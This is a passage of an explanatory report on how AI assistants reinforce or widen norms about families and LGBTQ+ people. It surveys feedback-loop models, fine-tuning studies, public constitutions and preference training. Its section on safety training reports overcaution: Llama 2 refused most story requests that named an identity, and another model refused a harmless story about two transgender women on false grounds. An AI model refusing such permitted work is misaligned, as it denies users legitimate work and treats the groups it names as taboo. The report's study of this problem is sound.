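(N − 1) × (assistant's trust in each user) × (each user's trust in the assistant) > 1.

When the value is at or below the threshold of 1, everyone eventually reaches the truth. With 100 users, trust only has to exceed 0.1 on both sides to cross that threshold. More users make it easier to cross, though Qiu and colleagues point out that people may give less weight to each opinion as the group grows.

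The theorem concerns false beliefs about a fact. It could apply to how many children live with a single parent, but not to whether such a household should count as a family, which has no measurable answer. The double counting could still matter for the second question, because someone might take an assistant's description of a normal family as independent confirmation of a view the assistant learned from people like them.

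Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small GPT model, on four political topics. Each copy held its own view and repeatedly revised it after consulting an "authority", another copy of the model that summarised everyone's views. On each topic, the group converged near one extreme. But the researchers had instructed the copies to treat the authority as an expert, and people may be harder to persuade.

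For evidence from real users, they used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and selected the 2.5 percent most concerned with morality, politics or religion. They then scored the diversity of these concepts from 0 (identical) to 1 (unrelated).

Over the year, this diversity fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The dates when the site switched to a new version provide better evidence. Most outside influences change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on one of those dates suggests that the new version caused it. The trend bent downward at all three switches where the data allowed this test.

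The researchers also tracked the most active 1 percent of users and controlled for who they were. The effect was again negative, but not significant at the usual 5 percent level (p = 0.07). For one of the three versions, the result also depended on how they measured diversity. They call the evidence preliminary and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. A new version might, for example, attract people with different tasks.

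WildChat also cannot show what happened to norms about family or gender, because the measure covers the range of subjects that users raise. That range could shrink or widen while users' views of families stayed the same. For example, users could raise more subjects while every story still featured a husband and wife.

### How an assistant could slow a changing norm

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a mathematical model that deals with norms directly. Each simulated user has a personal assistant that learns the user's values from past behaviour. Its estimate of those values is always somewhat out of date, so the assistant pulls the user back toward older ones.

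Suppose norms drift at a steady speed *v*. At each step, three things happen:

- The user closes a share *w* of the gap between their own values and current norms.
- The assistant pulls the user back by a share *a* of the gap between the user's values and its picture of them.
- The assistant updates that picture, closing a share *r* of the same gap.

In the long run, norms, user and assistant all move at speed *v*, with fixed distances between them. The assistant has to trail the user by *v/r* to keep moving at that speed. Its backward pull on the user is then *av/r*, so the user has to make up both this and the drift itself. Leaving out social influence and random noise, the user's distance behind current norms is

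lag = (*v/w*)(1 + *a/r*).

In the steady state that Tomašev and colleagues derive, with *v* = 0.01, *w* = 0.1, *a* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.05, the assistant trails the user by 0.2 and pulls them back by 0.04 per step. The user has to move 0.05 toward the norm at each step to make a net gain of 0.01, which requires a lag of 0.5 behind the norm. Without the assistant, the lag would be 0.1.

The formula partly supports the reply about frequent updates. If *r* rises from 0.05 to 0.2, the lag falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Faster updating reduces the assistant's drag, but some remains as long as the assistant has any pull and learns only from the past. The example also assumes a fairly strong pull and slow updating. At the paper's default settings, where *a* and *r* are equal, the assistant doubles the lag instead of multiplying it by five.

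The delay could spread if norms follow what people believe. Tomašev and colleagues model this in an extension where norms move a fixed share of the way toward the population's average values at each step. If that share is 0.1 and the other numbers stay the same, this slows norm change to half its speed when nobody has an assistant, and to one-sixth when everybody does.

These results come from theory and simulation, with no human data, and the model doesn't provide the values of *a* and *r* for a real assistant. In the main version, the assistant learns from a single user, so the assistant of a woman with a wife would already know about her marriage. This differs from a general model that assumes she has a husband. Another extension comes closer to that case by adding values that the developer sets for everyone. These shared values make distinct communities more alike, even when their members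 have little influence on one another.

The model also rests on the assumption that current norms are the right ones to follow, so any lag behind them counts as a loss. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is sometimes wrong. If a country turned against gay couples, an assistant that held its users to their earlier values would slow that change too.

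## Experiments in widening a model's norms

Developers can change a model's defaults without retraining it from scratch on new text. They can instead train the finished model further on chosen answers, on writing from a particular community, or on rules that the public helped to write. Researchers have tried all three, but they mostly measured direct answers or the probabilities of fixed sentences. Few checked what the model writes when nobody mentions identity.

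### Eighty written answers

One early attempt came from OpenAI, more than a year before ChatGPT. Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, tried to bring GPT-3 into line with a written set of values. Their method has seven steps:

1. Choose sensitive topics. They picked eight, including relationships, health and injustice.
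2. Write down how the model should behave on each topic.
3. Write questions. They wrote 80, of which 70 covered broad subjects such as housing in San Francisco and 10 targeted topics where the model had done badly.
4. Write the answers. A professional writer produced them, at 40 to 340 words each.
5. Fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on these examples.
6. Test it on new questions.
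7. Repeat, adding examples where the model is still weak. They did this once.

Their position on relationships comes close to rejecting exclusionary norms outright. They support whatever standards the people in a relationship agree on, and warn that promoting one standard could reinforce "unhealthy, unattainable, or imperialist ideals".

The main test consisted of 40 direct questions, including "Should two men be allowed to marry?" Raters who didn't know which model had written an answer scored it from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the chosen position. For the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, fine-tuning raised the average score on relationships from 3.04 to 4.23 and the average across all eight topics from about 2.9 to 3.9. Solaiman and Dennison tested eight model sizes, starting at 125 million parameters, and found that fine-tuning raised ratings at every size, with the largest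 models improving most. On most tests of general ability, the largest model stayed within one percentage point of its original score.

In a smaller, more open-ended test, the models completed phrases such as "Muslims are", and the researchers recorded the most common descriptive word. For the largest model, that word changed from "Brotherhood", which they read as a reference to Islamism, to "Heterosexual", which they acknowledged as a new bias. A single word is weak evidence, but it shows that a model can improve on direct questions while picking up a heteronormative association elsewhere.

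*The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) criticised the method as slow and expensive, and argued that the values of the engineers, writers and raters matter. PALMS partly supports the second point. One of the researchers wrote the first set of answers herself, and the model trained on them wrote worse and seemed more biased. With so few examples, one writer's habits can have a large effect.

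### Text by and about the people concerned

*WinoQueer* (2023) asked 295 LGBTQ+ adults, most of them American, which stereotypes had hurt them. It drew 182 claims from their replies and combined them with names, pronouns and nine identity groups to make 45,540 pairs of sentences. Each pair makes the same claim about two groups, such as "LGBTQ people are sinful" and "Heterosexual people are sinful". A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it rates the sentence about queer people as more likely, so a model with no preference scores 50.

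The researchers then trained 16 small models further, once on 118,894 news articles about LGBTQ+ issues and once on 4.3 million tweets about them.

| Model | Original score | After news | After tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (uncased) | 74.5 | 45.7 | 41.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 69.2 | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 96.9 | 97.2 | 87.6 |
| OPT-350m | 95.0 | 88.0 | 94.1 |
| Average of all 16 | 76.3 | 68.2 | 63.7 |

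(The paper prints a lower original average, 70.61, which doesn't match its scores for the individual models.)

The averages hide large differences. BERT overshot and linked the stereotypes more readily to straight people. All five GPT-type models, which write text from left to right as today's assistants do, still scored above 75 after training on tweets. Non-binary and asexual people also benefited less, and training on tweets slightly worsened the average score for non-binary people.

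The researchers concluded that text by community members works better than news about them. This fits the evidence that web text in African American English often comes from outsiders. But the researchers found the tweets through hashtags and did not check who wrote them, and tweets differ from news in many other ways. The test also covers stereotypes only in fixed sentences, not in generated text, so a model could score a perfect 50 and still never write about a gay couple.

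How a model portrays a group matters as well as whether it includes the group. In *Amplifying Trans and Nonbinary Voices*, Ungless, Dev and colleagues (2025) surveyed 120 trans and non-binary people in the United States and held workshops with 20 experts from the community. In an earlier trial, they had asked a model for five plots for a play about a transgender person called Alex. All five were about Alex's identity, but none were when they left out the word "transgender". A test that counts trans characters would rate all five plots about a transgender Alex as successes. Yet of the 104 people who answered a survey question about creative writing, 59 wanted a character's transition to be the focus less than half the time, and only five wanted it to be the focus more than half the time.

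### Rules written by the public

Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, trains a model with a list of written principles called a constitution. The model produces pairs of answers, the better answer in each pair is chosen according to a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and training makes answers like the chosen ones more likely.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) had 1,002 American adults propose principles and vote on them. The researchers then trained one model on the public's list and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same.

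*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls this process "a kind of rule by the majority". The actual rule was stricter. Software sorted participants into two groups according to how they voted, and each statement received a score:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees).

Suppose group A is twice the size of group B, and 95 percent of A and 50 percent of B agree with a statement. Overall, 80 percent of people agree, but the statement's score is only 0.475. The cut-off was about 0.72, so the statement would fail.

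This protects a minority that votes together, but not necessarily one defined by identity. If 1.7 percent of adults are non-binary, as in the figures Shieh and colleagues used, a sample this size would include about 17 non-binary people. If all 17 were in the smaller group of 386 and opposed a statement that everyone else supported, the statement would still score about 0.96. Huang and colleagues did not break down the votes by demographic group, partly to protect privacy, so their analysis cannot show whether anything like this happened.

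In practice the majority was fairly generous. The public's final list includes a principle that encourages acceptance of people of different races, ages, religions, sexual orientations and economic backgrounds. Another favours responses that acknowledge "more than one correct answer", which would suit a question about families. A proposal not to train AI on principles of diversity, equity and inclusion didn't get enough support. But the public's list doesn't mention gender identity or non-Western cultures. Anthropic's list has four principles about non-Western or poorer societies. It also has one against making unsupported assumptions about the user, which is the closest either list comes to a rule about defaults.

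The model trained on the public's list showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of BBQ, a test that asks questions without giving enough information to answer them. BBQ tests direct answers, and the researchers had no measure of how closely the model followed each principle. *C3AI* (2025) noted that how closely constitution-trained models follow their principles was still an open question.

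The public's emphasis on impartiality also made the model's answers to political survey questions 2 to 3 points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to answer more often. A model can therefore follow a rule about impartiality by not answering, without presenting a wider range of views.

### When every candidate answer is alike

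Developers more often learn what people want by showing them several answers and asking which is best. This works only if the answers differ. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do. The researchers recruited 15,000 people, with representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, to choose between answers to everyday requests. They had selected answers that expressed different values. Some were secular and others traditional or religious, and some stressed self-expression while others stressed economic and physical security. For example, a person struggling with a loss might want either words about faith or purely secular comfort.

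People's choices varied widely in every country. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models and let them answer freely. In English, all 21 favoured secular answers and self-expression, and their scores matched only 41 percent of people's preferences. A set of four answers from the same model included a traditional one only 15 percent of the time on average. Raising the temperature did not reliably help.

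In the other 85 percent of cases, someone who wanted a traditional answer had no way to say so. The same problem would affect stories about couples. If a model writes about two women in 0.5 percent of its love stories, roughly the rate Shieh and colleagues found, a set of four stories has about a 2 percent chance (1 − 0.995⁴) of including one. In the remaining sets, raters could not choose such a story even if they all wanted one.

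Zhang and colleagues widened the range of a model's answers by telling it to write four at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 percent, and the share with an answer stressing security rose from 30 to 53 percent. The answers were open-ended, but a GPT-4o judge classified them, with an accuracy of 80 to 91 percent on examples the researchers had labelled. The researchers then used this approach to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries.

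This dataset covers more of the world than the American constitution, and people often find it easier to choose between two answers than to write a general rule. But the dataset leaves open what a developer should do when people disagree. A developer who trains one model on everyone's combined choices can still serve only the majority.

### How training on preferences narrows output

Post-training can narrow the range of meanings in a model's answers, as it did in the tests on Olmo 3. A simplified calculation shows how a modest majority preference could contribute to this narrowing.

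Many training methods use the Bradley-Terry model, which turns people's choices into scores. If 60 percent of raters prefer answer A to answer B, A's score is higher by ln(60/40). Training then favours high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. A number called β sets the size of this penalty. When training strikes the best balance between the two,

new odds of A over B = old odds × (60/40)^(1/β).

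Suppose a pretrained model describes a married couple 70 percent of the time and a single parent 30 percent of the time, and 60 percent of raters prefer the married couple. With β = 1, the married couple's share rises to 78 percent. With β = 0.1, a weaker penalty, it rises above 99 percent, although 40 percent of raters preferred the single parent. If raters were evenly split, the share would stay at 70 percent. Real training is less tidy, but the formula shows how it can turn a mild preference into a near-certainty.

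The narrowing may not be limited to Olmo. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), a review, cites research in which alignment training reduced the diversity of models' concepts and no model matched the diversity of a human population.

The success of the four-answer instruction is compatible with the conclusion by Karouzos and colleagues that changes made when a model is used cannot repair the loss on their own. Karouzos and colleagues compared answers drawn separately, while Zhang and colleagues asked for several different answers together. Zhang and colleagues' result suggests that models can still produce a wider range when told to, but most users ask for one answer and so would not see it.

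### When safety training discourages talk of identity

Post-training can also stop a model from discussing a group at all. Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2024), in *We Don't Talk About That*, asked Llama 2 for stories and other short texts about people in everyday situations. When the prompt said only "someone" or "a person", the model refused 3.9 percent of the time. When the prompt named an identity, the model refused 55.4 percent of the time, with rates ranging from 9.8 percent for "a man" to 92.2 percent for "a white Christian".

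The model turned down more requests about cisgender people than about transgender people, for example, so it was not simply refusing to write about minorities. Devinney and colleagues suggest that developers had discouraged the model from discussing identity in general, and that naming a majority group draws attention to something people usually leave unsaid. As a result, users who tried to correct the default by naming an identity often got no story, while a prompt for a story about "someone" usually worked.

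Llama 2 dates from 2023, and newer models may refuse less, but researchers were still reporting the problem in 2025. Ungless and colleagues describe a model that declined to write a story about two transgender women on the grounds that it could not produce sexually suggestive content, though their request had not mentioned sex. People in their survey and workshops worried that such refusals make trans people seem taboo.

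### Three ways to answer "What is a family?"

Pluralistic alignment means designing a model to serve people with differing values instead of fitting it to one averaged set of values. In 2024 Sorensen and colleagues described three forms of it, and a model would answer DeepMind's question about families differently under each.

A model could present the range of reasonable answers. Its description of a family, for example, could include a married couple with children, a single parent and a child, two women without children, and several generations living together. This makes the answer longer, and someone has to decide which views are reasonable. It also works badly for fiction, because a love story needs a particular couple. The four-answer instruction, a partial test of this approach, greatly widened the range, but 40 percent of the sets still had no traditional answer.

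A model could instead answer within a tradition that the user names. Someone preparing a lesson for a Catholic parish would get a Catholic account of the family, and someone writing about a Hindu joint family would get an account that includes brothers, their wives and their children. But users who name no tradition would still get the default, and naming an identity can bring out stereotypes, as it did when Gemma 3 played a gay man. Zhang and colleagues tested whether four methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, could steer models toward particular values. All four worked poorly with ordinary sampled answers, even when those answers came from 21 different models. They worked much better with varied sets of answers from a single model.

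The third option is to match a population's shares over many samples. At the American rate, three or four love stories in every 200 would feature a same-sex couple. This would correct a model that writes none, but most users would still never see such a story, and a developer would have to choose which country's figures to use. Matching opinions instead of households would also reproduce a population's prejudices. The survey in five countries found that people's preferences varied widely and the models' answers did not, so the models were far from matching people's values. It did not test which families the models described.

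### Whose politics

Each of these methods needs a target, and critics object that choosing one imposes the developer's politics. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "woke AI", which required federal agencies to buy only language models that were truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. It cited diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma that models should avoid. The order covered only government purchases.

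The objection has some merit. If a developer raises the share of same-sex couples in a model's stories, users may never learn that anyone made that decision. Religious users can also reasonably complain about the current defaults, since models have been found to lean toward secular values.

One reply is that leaving a default alone is also a choice. Solaiman and Dennison wrote of injustice that "lack of a position is still a position". Developers choose which web pages to keep, which answers to show raters and how strongly to train on the results, so no version of an assistant is free of their decisions. But it doesn't follow that any particular correction is right. Solaiman and Dennison also argued that no single organisation should decide how models everywhere behave, and warned that setting positions for large groups could marginalise minorities.

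A model can avoid much of the disagreement when it answers a direct question about families. Some children live with two mothers and others with a grandfather, so a definition of family that leaves them out is inaccurate, whatever one thinks of those households. The model can include them and still report that people disagree about marriage. When it writes a love story, however, it has to pick a couple, so the developer has to decide how often that couple should be two men or two women.
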